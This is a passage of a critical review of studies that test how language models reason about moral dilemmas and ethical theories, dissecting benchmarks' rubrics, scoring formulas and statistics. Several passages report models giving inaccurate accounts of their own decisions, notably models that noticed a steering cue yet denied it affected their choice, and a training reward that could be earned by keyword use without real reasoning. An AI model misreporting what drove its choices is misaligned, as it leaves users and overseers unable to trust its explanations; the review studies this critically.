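Zhu and Lazar collected no human answers to the dilemmas, and they acknowledge that without them nobody can tell whether a score of 60% is good or bad. The original paper contains a small comparison of this kind, in which Chiu and colleagues asked 11 trained philosophers to write high-quality arguments of about 500 words on 30 of the cases, with half of the arguments for each conclusion. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, the philosophers did much worse than the models. If it follows the printed equation, which runs from −1 to 1, then 0.53 equals about 77 out of 100, slightly better than the models.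 On either reading, the philosophers lost between a quarter and a half of the marks. This is probably the best evidence for Zhu and Lazar's view that an answer can leave things out and still be well reasoned.

The omissions may still be harmful. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 89% of the human criteria in its lists, but its answers scored only 71. The judge answered a different question in each case, so the 18-point gap doesn't exactly measure how much the model could list but left out of its answers. Still, some of the gap very likely reflects considerations that the model could list but a person asking for advice would never see.

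### Making the criteria more general

Zhu and Lazar also object to how the philosophers wrote their criteria. The philosophers were instructed to list points that most good answers would include, but many of their criteria reward one particular argument. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 criteria for the public dilemmas against this instruction and proposed replacements, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. The two models changed 44% of the criteria. With the revised criteria, the mean score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

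Some of the original criteria are hard to defend. In a case about someone who hesitates to take medication, an answer earned points for describing the bad precedent set by habitually ignoring one's therapist, which a good adviser could skip. The replacement gives credit for addressing the significance of the therapist's recommendation while considering the person's reasons for hesitating. But almost any sensible answer would do this, and the scores reflect it. In a follow-up check, the larger models' scores rose from 58.5 to 96.3 on the rewritten criteria and stayed at about 87 on the unchanged ones. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, ended up within a point of GPT-5.4.

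The new criteria are fairer but also much easier, and it is difficult to say how much each difference contributed to the increase. The 44% figure also depends on how strictly the reviewer reads the rule. When three models from different companies judged a sample, all three faulted only 24% of the human-written criteria and 6% of the model-written ones. The lower figure could mean that models follow the rule better or that the judges were biased toward model-written text. No humans checked the rule independently. The philosophers had also been told to make each criterion highly specific to the case, which was in tension with the rule.

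The generality rule is a poor guide for judging how well an answer represents ethical traditions. Most good answers to the woman with the ailing father will not mention that Confucius wanted respect for parents as well as support. A reviewer who applied the rule would have to remove that criterion or reduce it to something like "considers family obligations". The model could then get full marks even if its answer contained nothing distinctively Confucian.

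### What each side added

Zhu and Lazar next looked at what appeared in only one side's lists. They used 100 cases chosen to favour the philosophers and counted a criterion only if a text comparison and a model judge both found it to be unique. Across 11 models, they counted 5,748 criteria that only the models had and 2,542 that only the philosophers had. Another model sorted them by type, and these are the main categories, with one narrower label for relationships:

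| Type of consideration | Only in human lists | Only in model lists |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences, both good and bad | 917 | 878 |
| Practical wisdom, including how to present the problem | 542 | 2,559 |
| Epistemic humility, such as admitting uncertainty | 285 | 829 |
| Duties, rights and personal autonomy | 237 | 397 |
| What someone's role requires, and its limits | 176 | 173 |
| *Narrower label:* effects on relationships or trust | 75 | 57 |

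Most of the models' advantage comes from two categories, practical wisdom and epistemic humility. Without them, the models' lead shrinks from 2.3:1 to about 1.4:1. These categories include advice to present the dilemma in a balanced way, connect the reasoning to the conclusion, suggest practical steps and separate facts from assumptions. This is good advice for almost any answer, and Zhu and Lazar concede that some of it may not count as a moral consideration.

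In one case that shows the difference, a music journalist has to decide whether to write an anniversary piece about a beloved band after allegations against its singer. Only the philosophers pointed out that someone else might write the piece anyway, that the other members of the band may be blameless, and that readers would be the immediate cause of any benefit to the band. Only GPT-5.4's output mentioned that being a lifelong fan could bias the journalist, that the investigation was unfinished, and that an editor could help. All of these points are worth raising, but the philosophers' points are the ones that ethical theories disagree about, such as whether it matters that the harm would happen anyway.

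A similar split appears within the counts for duties. The philosophers more often added a general duty or right (101 to 31), while the models more often added a point about deception or manipulation (185 to 23).

The sorting makes care ethics hard to see. The instructions classed effects on relationships as consequences unless the criterion was specifically about caregiving or repairing a relationship. The sorter would probably have filed a criterion saying that moving away would change what the woman and her father are to each other under consequences, and a care ethicist would object to that classification. None of the 11 categories was for religion.

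### Finding what matters in a messy story

Readers of the Himalayan dilemma hardly have to identify the considerations themselves, because the text spells out that going on would risk Alex's health and that turning back would damage careers. Messages from real people are rarely this explicit. In a survey of 69 evaluations, Snoswell and colleagues found only one that made models extract the morally relevant details from raw information.

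*Discerning What Matters* tested whether models handle dilemmas differently when the morally relevant facts are harder to find. Kilov and colleagues gave six models 12 short dilemmas from published research, then 12 new ones without morally loaded language and with the important facts hidden among irrelevant ones. The models had to identify the relevant features, say how much each one mattered and why, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. In each experiment, almost 600 members of the public compared pairs of answers without being told which came from models.

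Four of the six models beat the human answers at identifying what mattered in the published dilemmas. None did in the new ones, and three were significantly worse. The differences are modest, although the researchers call the reversal striking. Their estimates imply that readers would prefer GPT-4o's answer to the human one about 58% of the time in the first experiment, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's about 41% of the time in the second.

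The researchers also picked the best human answer to each dilemma, which made the humans harder to beat. Professional philosophers did no better than the other humans in the second experiment, so either philosophical training doesn't help with such cases or lay readers can't tell that it does. The models tested are long out of date, and models did well on Lazar's later, larger test. The worry about tidy test cases remains reasonable, but this experiment is no longer good evidence that current models fail on messy ones.

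### How wide a range of values?

Models might also keep returning to the same few values. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, looked for this in 1,618 real dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They rewrote the posts to make them harder for models to recognise, then asked the models for a verdict and a short explanation, once for each human comment on the post. They sorted the values in all the explanations into 60 types.

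The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of the values they mentioned, while the humans' ten most common made up only 35.2% of theirs. Nine values were on both lists. The biggest difference was in autonomy, which made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of the humans'. A communitarian or a Confucian would have good reason to dislike the models' emphasis on autonomy. The 60 types of value include tradition and family, but not faith.

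Those percentages pool all the dilemmas, but a user sees one dilemma at a time, and within a single dilemma the gap was smaller. Russo and colleagues measured the spread of values in each dilemma with normalised entropy, which is 0 if every mention is of the same value and 1 if the mentions are spread evenly. It averaged 0.46 for models and 0.57 for humans. The comparison is still a little unfair to the models, because it compares one model's repeated answers with answers from many different people. The models were also older, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the forum's users write in English and probably share many Western assumptions.

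The narrowness was fairly easy to reduce. When the researchers gave models sets of values that people often mention on the topic, the share of the top ten fell to 51.3%. They then combined several such sets into a single answer and showed it to 100 people alongside an ordinary one. Readers rated the combined answer higher for reflecting more perspectives (4.46 out of 7, against 4.11), but preferred it only 51.6% of the time. If the preferences used in training are similar, relying on them will do little to widen the range.

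## Reasoning inside a named theory: MoReBench-Theory and later tests

MoReBench-Theory, the companion set to *MoReBench*, names one of five theories for each dilemma, and the model has to reason from that theory alone. Models scored highest on Kantian deontology and utilitarianism, and *MoReBench* concludes that models are partial to those two. The scores can't establish this, because each theory had its own dilemmas and rubrics.

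### Two kinds of contract

MoReBench-Theory has 150 dilemmas, 30 for each theory. A third are everyday requests for advice, a third are cases in which an AI system must act, and a third come from ethics papers, debating competitions and case studies. The philosophers who wrote the rubrics had to reason only within the assigned theory, using a one-paragraph definition of it. The models received the same definition along with the dilemma.

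Three of the theories are Kantian deontology, Aristotelian virtue ethics and act utilitarianism, which the benchmark calls "Benthamite" after Jeremy Bentham. The other two base morality on agreement.

*Scanlonian contractualism*, named after T. M. Scanlon, holds that an action is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, willing agreement among free and equal people. One principle might let grown children leave a sick parent for better-paid work if they arrange care. The ailing father could object that he would spend his last years without his daughter. She could object to a principle that forbade leaving, because her children would have to leave school. A contractualist weighs the strongest individual complaints against each other. Small gains to a thousand customers of her new employer would not add up to outweigh one person's serious complaint.

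*Gauthierian contractarianism*, named after David Gauthier, starts from self-interest. Moral rules are the ones that rational people would agree to in an imaginary bargain, where everyone tries to gain as much as possible and concedes only what the others need to agree. The bargainers feel neither altruism nor spite, and none of them gained a stronger position by making the others worse off. They might well agree that children should support aged parents, since anyone who lives long enough would benefit. But the father's loneliness matters only to the extent that it affects what he would accept. Critics complain that the theory offers little to people who have little to bargain with, such as a sick old man.

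A model that is given a definition of the theory has an easier task than a chatbot that is simply asked what Scanlon would say. The scores also depend on how accurate the definitions are. The "Benthamite" definition allows well-being to mean happiness, satisfied preferences or fulfilled needs, whereas Bentham counted only pleasure and the absence of pain. A model could therefore get full marks for an argument that Bentham would have rejected.

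### Are models partial to Kant and Bentham?

Fourteen models took the test. These are their scores out of 100:

| Theory | Reasoning traces, mean | Reasoning traces, lowest to highest | Final answers, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | 65.9 | 44.6–75.4 | 77.4 |
| Benthamite act utilitarianism | 64.8 | 33.3–79.0 | 76.0 |
| Scanlonian contractualism | 62.6 | 41.3–72.0 | 73.1 |
| Aristotelian virtue ethics | 58.0 | 27.9–74.7 | 73.5 |
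| Gauthierian contractarianism | 56.7 | 27.3–72.2 | 68.8 |

The researchers drew their conclusion from the traces, where virtue ethics trails utilitarianism by 6.8 points. The gap is only 2.5 points in the final answers. Contractarianism scores lowest in both.

MoReBench also stresses how much the models differ on virtue ethics and contractarianism, but they differ just as much on utilitarianism. On every theory, the lowest-scoring traces came from one of Google's Gemini models, which again scored far higher on their answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9 on virtue ethics in its traces and 74.6 in its answers, so the low score probably reflects the summarised traces more than the model's grasp of the theory.

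The differences between theories were statistically significant (F(4,52) = 19.71, p < 0.001). In follow-up comparisons, models scored significantly higher on both Kantian deontology and utilitarianism than on virtue ethics or contractarianism. The degrees of freedom fit an analysis of 70 averages, one for each model on each theory. The test therefore shows that another model would probably have a similar gap on the same dilemmas, though not that the gap would remain with new dilemmas and rubrics.

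If all the models score lower under one theory than another, they may be weaker at reasoning within that theory, or its rubric may be harder. A Kantian rubric can give credit for a few standard steps, such as stating the principle behind an action and asking whether everyone could act on it, while a virtue rubric might give credit for judging what courage requires in a particular case, which is harder to anticipate.

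Some evidence counts against this explanation. GPT-5's answers scored between 76.2 and 81.3 on all five theories, so the rubrics were about equally manageable for at least one model. Claude Opus 4.1's scores ranged from 55.6 on contractarianism to 73.2 on Kantian deontology, but its answers were less than half the average length, and short answers may lose more marks on a theory that takes longer to set up.

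Philosophers could settle much of this by writing rubrics for all five theories on the same dilemmas, then answering the dilemmas themselves under each theory. If they also lost more marks on contractarianism, harder rubrics would be the more likely cause of the models' lower scores there.

"Partial" is also an odd word for the result. The models were told to use a theory, so a low score indicates less skill with that theory, not a preference for another. The researchers suggest preference training and the prevalence of the two theories in academic writing as possible causes, but they tested neither. MINT Lab's review also suggests preference training.

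### A small model that leaned towards virtue

An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, found a different leaning, toward virtue ethics, when they tested a model without naming a theory. They started with 680 two-option dilemmas on which people had disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through each one as a utilitarian, as a deontologist and as a virtue ethicist, and its choices became the answer key. An and Du kept the 171 dilemmas on which those three choices were not all the same, and tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 50 of them. It scored 0.586 for virtue ethics and 0.207 for each of the other two theories.

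Those scores come from before the main training, but An and Du had already trained the model to write out its reasoning in a set format, using equal shares of examples from the three theories.

The lead is smaller than it looks. The raw score for a theory is the share of its recommended actions that the model chose. An and Du convert the raw scores with a softmax function, which makes them add up to 1 and can stretch the differences between them:

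*score for a theory = exp(raw score ÷ τ) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all three theories*

The gap between two raw scores is therefore τ times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the final scores. After later training on utilitarianism, the model scored 0.964 for utilitarianism and 0.014 for deontology, so their raw scores differed by 4.23τ. Raw scores run from 0 to 1, so this difference is at most 1 and τ is at most about 0.24. If τ was the same throughout, virtue ethics originally led by 1.04τ, or at most 25 percentage points.

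The lead might not reflect any interest in virtue either. With two options and three theories, at least two theories must share an option. In one dilemma, a soldier faces a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. According to the answer key, a utilitarian kills him, while a deontologist and a virtue ethicist refuse, so a model that refuses gets credit for both. If virtue ethics usually shares an option with one of the other two theories, a model could score highest on it without considering anyone's character.

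The result counts against the general claim that language models lean towards Kant and Bentham. It doesn't refute the MoReBench-Theory scores, because it concerns one small model's choices and not its skill at applying a theory on request.

### The right verdict for the wrong reason

An and Du then trained three copies of the model, one for each theory. Each copy earned 3 points for choosing its theory's action and up to 2 more for using words from a list associated with that theory. On the 50 test dilemmas, the utilitarian copy's score rose from 0.207 to 0.964 and the deontological copy's from 0.207 to 0.657. The virtue copy did not improve. An and Du used the same 50 dilemmas to pick the best scores from any point in training, so the scores are probably somewhat inflated.

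The utilitarian result is still an impressive change in behaviour, but it is weak evidence that the model learned to reason as a utilitarian. A copy could earn the full reward by using the right words anywhere in its reasoning and picking the right option, whatever argument connected the two, and the final test measured only which options it picked.

Kant drew a similar distinction in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*. His shopkeeper charges every customer the same fair price, as duty requires, but does so because honesty is good for business.

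Suppose a model tells the woman with the ailing father, "A Kantian would stay, because your father would be heartbroken if you broke your promise." Many Kantians might agree that she should stay, but the reason is a utilitarian one. The mistake matters in practice if her father's memory fails and he forgets the promise. The model's reason then no longer applies, but the Kantian reason, that she gave her word, still does. If she relies on the model's account, she will be wrong about what a Kantian would tell her to do.

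Verdicts are also poor evidence because different theories often lead to the same one. An and Du set aside about three quarters of their dilemmas because all three theories led to the same answer. In one of these, a police officer faces an armed man who is threatening to kill his victim and won't drop his weapon, and the officer should shoot under all three theories. A model could give the expected answer using any of the theories or none of them.

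An answer key with only one virtuous option also doesn't allow for disagreement within a theory. Two Aristotelians could agree that the woman needs both loyalty and good sense but disagree about the job, and one of them would be marked wrong.

### Trolley problems under ten framings

Naming a theory can change what a model decides. In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models 27 trolley problems, from the classic choice between one life and five to absurd versions with lobsters and a priceless painting. The models had to say whether they would pull the lever and explain why. They answered each problem once with no moral guidance and once under each of nine moral framings, for a total of 3,780 answers.

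| Framing | Lever pulled (%) | Explanation contradicts answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 82 | 5 |
| Virtue ethics | 80 | 5 |
| Altruism | 76 | 6 |
| Fairness and equality | 67 | 6 |
| None (default) | 66 | 8 |
| Deontology | 63 | 14 |
| Egoism | 61 | 8 |
| Safety first | 44 | 7 |
| Obeying the law | 37 | 7 |
| Family loyalty | 31 | 9 |

Family loyalty moved the average most, by 35 points, followed by obeying the law (29) and safety (22). Utilitarianism moved it by 16 and deontology by only 3. However, the utilitarian framing was a single sentence, while the deontological one was a list of rules, so some of the differences may come from the wording.

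The small shift under deontology may not be a failure, since most deontologists don't object to saving five people by destroying a painting. The average also hides larger changes in individual cases. When pulling the lever meant sacrificing oneself, every model pulled it by default, but only 69% did under deontology. Many deontologists would call that sacrifice admirable but not required, a view that a yes-or-no answer can't express.

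More worryingly, 14% of the explanations under deontology (about 53 of 378) argued against the answer they came with. Ding and colleagues found that models tended to cite a rule against harming innocent people and then decide by consequences when the stakes were high. A test that graded only the verdicts or only the explanations would miss these contradictions.

Under family loyalty, 81% of the answers favored saving a best friend instead of five strangers, compared with 13% under fairness. The models also accepted a bribe 75% of the time. But a friend is not family, and putting family first gives no special reason to take bribes. The models may have treated loyalty as permission to look after one's own interests, which few defenders of family duty would accept as their view. The bribery figures may be unreliable, though, because the paper gives two different rates for utilitarianism, 0%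 in the text and 41% in an appendix.

Virtue ethics was within two points of utilitarianism. Perhaps the models reduced virtue to benevolence, or perhaps a good person would pull the lever in most of these cases. Ding and colleagues had no record of what virtue ethicists themselves would decide, so they could show that a framing changes verdicts but not whether it changes them in the right direction.

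### One theory, several wordings

A model that represents a theory well should also apply it the same way when someone rephrases the question. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tried to test this with four scenarios, three theories and three wordings for each combination. In one scenario, a dying mother with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child comforts her by saying he is at the grocery store. Three small open models answered each question. The researchers translated the answers into formal logic, with help from Gemini, and looked for contradictions between pairs of answers about the same scenario and theory.

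The paper reports contradiction rates of up to 78%, but that figure is seven out of nine pairs, all from the dementia scenario under deontology. Across the whole study, the paper's tables add up to 19 contradictory pairs out of 108, or about 18%. The rate was 25% for deontology, 19% for utilitarianism and 8% for virtue ethics.

Even 18% may be too high, because the wordings were not really equivalent. None of the prompts named a theory; they only hinted at one, and the hints conflicted. One deontological prompt described lying to the mother as a violation of a universal duty to tell the truth. Another described telling her the truth as putting a rigid rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. In both, the question was whether the action was morally correct, but the actions were opposites and the prompts appealed to different duties. A strict Kantian and a deontologist who recognises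 several competing duties would disagree about these cases, so a model that answered them differently might only be following the cues.

The standard for a contradiction was also loose. Llama hedged on both of those prompts and expressed some sympathy for the lie. In the first answer, it wrote that the matter depended on motives and consequences, and in the second, that one had to weigh honesty against harm. Nokhiz and colleagues use this pair as their worked example of inconsistency, on the grounds that describing what a choice depends on differs from stating an obligation to weigh things. Most readers would probably consider the two answers much the same.

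The study's question is a good one, and a fairer test of it would be easy to run. The test would name the theory in the prompt, keep the action fixed, and change only the irrelevant words. But a model could pass that test and still misrepresent the theory. If the action were a lie and the model's answer was always that Kant would approve, the model would be consistent but almost certainly wrong, since Kant was notoriously strict about lying.

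### Training a model to argue from five theories

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, came closer to training a model to argue faithfully, and included care ethics. They collected 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to check that the character in each could fulfil either of two duties but not both. They then had Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model, argue each dilemma from the standpoints of Kantian deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory.

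For each combination of dilemma and theory, the model wrote eight arguments and compared every pair in both orders, judging them on logic, rhetoric and how well they dealt with opposing views. It was then trained to produce more arguments like the winners.

The model became more decisive after training. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict on ambiguous dilemmas from another collection 14.3% of the time before training and 6.6% afterward. Its advice on everyday problems also became far more direct.

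The model's judgment did not improve on the other measures. In everyday advice, it accepted the user's framing of the problem slightly more often (7.5%, up from 5.2%). It still sided with the person telling the story in about 44% of cases where it was given both sides. Its accuracy at choosing the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. That drop is small and comes from a single training run, and choosing a fable's moral is a rather indirect test of moral judgment. It is safer to conclude that a model can become much more consistent without improving on anything else the researchers measured.

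The change in how often the model accepts the user's framing matters for advice. If the woman writes that leaving would be selfish, a model that takes this for granted will give her a Kantian or care-based argument that rests on a premise many Kantians and care ethicists would question. Showing the original model four worked examples made it even more consistent than training did, but the model then accepted the user's framing in 29% of cases.

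Training also made the model's arguments for all five theories sound much the same. The model wrote "must" and "should" more often and "because" less often, and 86% of the stylistic features the researchers tracked shifted in the same direction for all five theories. Kantian vocabulary became rarer in the Kantian arguments, falling from 21.9 to 18.9 words per thousand. This could be harmless, since a good Kantian argument doesn't need much jargon. The commanding tone is a more serious problem for care ethics, since a care ethicist may refuse to choose between the options.

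De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues did not measure whether the arguments were faithful to their theories. The criteria rewarded good arguments in general, and no human assessed the model's arguments. An argument labelled "care ethics" could have won its comparisons by adding up benefits persuasively.

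## Which theory a model's explanation leans on: the MoralLens study

People who ask for advice seldom name a theory, so the model picks the kind of reason it gives them. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (May 2025), Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used a method they call MoralLens to measure whether those reasons came from consequentialism or deontology. Models gave more consequentialist reasons when they explained a decision they had already made than when they reasoned before deciding. The evidence for that shift is fairly solid, but it is much less clear that the reasons belong to the theories the researchers assigned them to.

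### Sixteen reasons for saving someone

Each of the 640 vignettes is a trolley problem about a self-driving car with failed brakes. The car will kill one of two groups, and the model has to choose which to save, for example a boy or an elderly man. The groups differ in age, gender, social status, fitness and number of people (from one to five).

After reading about 100 answers, the researchers drew up a list of 16 kinds of reason. They counted eight as consequentialist, including the number of lives, the years a survivor would have left, and a person's future or past contribution to society. They counted the other eight as deontological, including treating everyone as equals, choosing at random, following the law and saving the vulnerable. A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then listed the reasons in each answer, starting with the most relevant.

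The score is the weighted share of consequentialist reasons minus the weighted share of deontological ones, so it runs from −1 (all deontological) to +1 (all consequentialist). A reason's weight is 1 divided by its place in the judge's list.

Suppose the choice is between three elderly women and one boy, and a model writes: "Every life matters equally, so the car should save the three women. They are also frailer." The judge might list equality first, the number of lives second and vulnerability third. Only the second is consequentialist:

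*score = (1/2 − 1 − 1/3) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = −0.45*

If the judge had put the number of lives first and equality second, the same answer would have scored +0.09. The order matters less in practice, because the average answer contained only 1.72 reasons.

### Before and after the decision

In one version of the test, the models reasoned step by step and then chose. In the other, they chose and then explained. These are the average scores across all models:

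| Groups differ in | Reasoning before deciding | Explaining afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.364 | 0.576 |
| Fitness | 0.028 | 0.243 |
| Social status | −0.042 | 0.103 |
| Gender | −0.143 | −0.003 |
| **All vignettes** | **0.052** | **0.230** |

Samway and colleagues write in their abstract that models' chains of thought tend to favour deontological principles, but the average score of 0.052 doesn't support this. It is close to even and slightly consequentialist (about 53 consequentialist reasons to 47 deontological ones). The average also depends heavily on the mix of dilemmas. Without the ones about age, which invite talk of remaining years, it would be −0.052. Some individual models do lean towards deontology when they reason before answering, but "about even" would be a better summary of the whole set.

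The shift between the two columns is stronger evidence. It ranges from 0.14 to 0.22 across all four kinds of dilemma and is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001). But the two versions differed in a heading as well as in order. Models kept putting any section headed "Scratchpad" first, so the researchers renamed it "Reasoning" when it had to come second. They also checked the judge's labels against human ones only for answers that reasoned first, where agreement was fairly good (F1 = 0.82).

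Reasoning first also changed the decisions. When group sizes differed, models that reasoned first saved 79% of the extra lives they could have saved, compared with 64% for models that chose first. Yet the models that chose first explained their choices by outcomes more often. Samway and colleagues suspect that a quick choice follows associations from training, and that the model then builds a consequentialist case for it. For instance, a model that saved one doctor instead of five criminals could cite the doctor's future patients.

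This is plausible, and the reasons models gave before deciding tracked their decisions more closely than the reasons they gave afterwards. But each answer contained only one of the two, so the study can't show that any particular explanation misreported the reasons for a choice.

### Group size and training

Every model gave more deontological reasons when the two groups were the same size and more consequentialist ones when the sizes differed. This is unsurprising, since nobody can appeal to saving more lives when the numbers are equal. The difference was larger in models that did better on a general knowledge test. A model's mix of deontological and consequentialist reasons therefore depends partly on the dilemmas it is given.

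Training a model to reason at length seems to push it towards consequentialism. In five of six pairs, the reasoning model scored higher than its ordinary counterpart, and the average shift was 0.16. The exception, DeepSeek R1, scored 0.05 lower. All six reasoning models also saved more lives.

But the wording of a question can matter more than this kind of training. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) re-examined a claim that an OpenAI reasoning model was more utilitarian than GPT-4o. In the classic trolley problem, GPT-4o answered in favor of pulling the lever 14% of the time when asked "Should I pull the lever?" and 99% of the time when asked whether pulling it was morally permissible. Most of the difference came from refusals and evasive answers. The experiment covered only verdicts, not the reasons for them, but MoralLens also relied on one basic wording.

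The study also compares models before and after preference training, which MINT Lab blames in its review for a partiality towards utilitarianism and deontology. After this training, three of four open models gave more deontological reasons, by 0.05 to 0.15, while the smallest moved 0.07 the other way. All four saved more lives. In this small sample, preference training usually made the explanations less consequentialist, although the choices looked more consequentialist. The test cannot show whether training favours both theories over others, because MoralLens has no category for the others.

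### Is "save the vulnerable" deontological?

Two graduate students in machine learning checked whether the judge's labels captured the right reasons, but not whether the researchers had assigned each reason to the right theory.

MoralLens defines "save the vulnerable" only as prioritizing whoever is more vulnerable. A deontologist could defend this as a duty to the person with the strongest claim. A rule utilitarian, who judges actions by the rules that would do the most good if people generally followed them, could also defend it because everyone is safer in a society that protects the frail. Samway and colleagues concede that their consequentialist category mostly captures act utilitarianism.

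A care ethicist would classify the reason as neither consequentialist nor deontological. In *Protecting the Vulnerable*, Goodin argues that people have responsibilities to anyone who is vulnerable to their actions and choices, including people they have promised nothing. The blog essay *The Vulnerability Principle* likens his theory to care ethics on the grounds that both treat people as interdependent, whereas traditional consequentialism and deontology start from independent individuals.

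In one published example, a model had to choose between saving two homeless people and saving two executives. Its reasoning treated a coin flip as the fairest option, but it chose the homeless people because they might lack the resources to recover from an injury. The judge assigned four labels, all deontological, so the answer scores −1, even though the deciding reason was about what would happen to the survivors.

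Equality is no easier to classify. The philosopher John Taurek argued that there is no need to save the larger group just because it is larger. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replied that the larger number counts for more because each person counts equally. The invented answer about the three women makes the same argument. If equality and vulnerability both counted as consequentialist, the same answer's score would rise from −0.45 to +1. The results also fit Parfit's argument, since models that appealed to equality more often tended to save the larger group.

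Other labels could move in the opposite direction, from consequentialist to deontological. Some deontologists defend a duty to save the greater number, arguing that everyone has a claim to rescue. And saving people for their past contributions is odd to call consequentialist, because it cannot bring about what they have already done. It looks more like gratitude, which W. D. Ross, a deontologist, listed among our duties.

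A two-way scheme can therefore make one tradition's reason look like support for another. Suppose a model tells the woman with the ailing father to stay because he depends on her. The nearest label is probably "save the vulnerable", so a care ethicist's reason would count as evidence that the model leans towards deontology.

The scheme also cannot detect the absence of a reason that models never gave. The researchers built their list of reasons from what models wrote about strangers in front of a car, a scenario that involves no family ties or promises. A reason missing from those responses could not get onto the list, so leaving it out would not affect a model's score. Samway and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed virtue ethics, care ethics and non-Western thought.

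Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, used a finer scheme of ten principles, including keeping promises, gratitude and respect. People and models judged the same short cases and picked the principles behind their verdicts. The three leading models matched the majority's verdict about 88% of the time. But in everyday cases, the principles chosen by a model and a person overlapped by only 0.35 on average, where 1 means identical choices. The overlap between two people was 0.42, so models shared people's reasons only a little less than people shared each other's. The leading models overlapped with one another by 0.69, which suggests that someone who consults several chatbots may get much the same reasons from each.

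### Reasoning or rhetoric?

Even perfect labels would show only which reasons a model states. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, argue that models have learned to sound morally mature without reasoning that way. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas and used a language model to sort the answers into Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The judging model placed 86% of the answers in the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% for people.

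Their main evidence for a gap between words and choices is what they call *moral decoupling*. Some mid-sized models, such as Llama 4 Scout, gave high-stage justifications for choices that the researchers associated with lower stages. But Kohlberg scored people's reasons, not their choices. In his best-known dilemma, a man can steal a drug to save his dying wife or refuse to, and people can defend either choice at any stage, so a high-stage argument for a "low-stage" choice isn't necessarily incoherent.

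The result is also partly circular, as Kasat and colleagues acknowledge, because the language of Kohlberg's top stages resembles what developers reward in training. Across all the models, the reasons models gave and the choices they made were strongly associated (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). The study shows that models often talk about principles, but its claim that this talk is only rhetoric is still a hypothesis.

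An experiment that changes what influences a choice gives better evidence. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two groups to save and added a cue supporting one group, such as a sentence saying that the user would prefer it. Sometimes the cue backfired, and the models chose that group less often. The researchers then asked the models whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence the decision. In 78% of the backfiring trials, the model identified the cue but said it had made no difference.

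Some of those denials were true, because a cue's effect shows up across many trials, and in many single trials the model would probably have made the same choice without it. Models also differed. DeepSeek acknowledged the influence in 92% of its few backfiring trials in the group-saving task. Still, such frequent denials are hard to reconcile with a clear shift in the choices, so a model's account of its decision can evidently leave out something that affected it.

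The theory a model names is an even weaker guide. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, had five models judge 100 scenarios and name the theory they had used, with their reasoning mode on and off. Switching modes changed the verdict in 1% to 9% of scenarios, depending on the model, and the named theory in 9% to 19%. Some of this variation is noise, because models also named different theories in 4% to 22% of scenarios when they answered the same question three times in the same mode. But a named theory that varies this much while the verdict stays the same is unlikely to explain the verdict.

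### Five frameworks in one answer

Models may not rely on a single theory. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), Huang, Kwak and An had GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B answer 1,200 moral questions in four written steps. For each step, a model judge divided 100 points among the five theories used in MoReBench-Theory. The theory with the most points changed in 55% to 58% of moves from one step to the next, and stayed the same throughout only about one answer in six. Utilitarianism received the most points in the third step for all three models, perhaps because that step's instruction to consider multiple perspectives prompted them to weigh harms and benefits.

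The switches between theories are probably smaller than they sound. Utilitarianism led the third step with an average of only about 28 points, when an even split would give each theory 20. With margins this narrow, a small change in the judge's marks could look like a change of theory.

Human annotators' point splits had an average cosine similarity of 0.86 with the judge's, where 1 means the same proportions. This doesn't establish that the judge's splits are reliable, because a high similarity is easy to get when the points are spread out. A judge that gave all five theories 20 points each would score 0.89 against a split of 35, 25, 20, 15 and 5.

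The evidence also conflicts on whether the switches made sense. Llama averaged 0.19 out of 1 on a measure of how well it justified them. Answers with no switches automatically got a 1, and these made up 17.7% of Llama's answers, so the judge must have given almost no credit for the switches. But human annotators considered 94% of the switches they saw to be logically justified. A good adviser might well move from a promise to its consequences and back, so switching by itself isn't evidence of confusion.

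Huang and colleagues also trained *linear probes*, which are simple statistical models, to predict the judge's point split from the two open models' internal activations at the end of each step. The probes' errors were 17% to 22% smaller than those of a baseline that used only the step's position in the sequence, so the activations do contain information about the theories. But the researchers took those activations just after the model had written the step, so the probes may simply have detected what the text was about.

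Researchers have to alter a model's internal activity to find out whether that activity affects a choice. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) makes the same point about activity that researchers have labelled as ethical, which may be prominent without having much influence. Huang and colleagues altered the activity of Qwen and Llama by adding a direction associated with sticking to one theory. Before the alteration, both models were slightly more accurate when they kept to one theory than when they switched. Adding the direction widened that gap from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points in Qwen and erased it in Llama. The altered models also ran at lower numerical precision than the unaltered ones, which could account for some of the difference.

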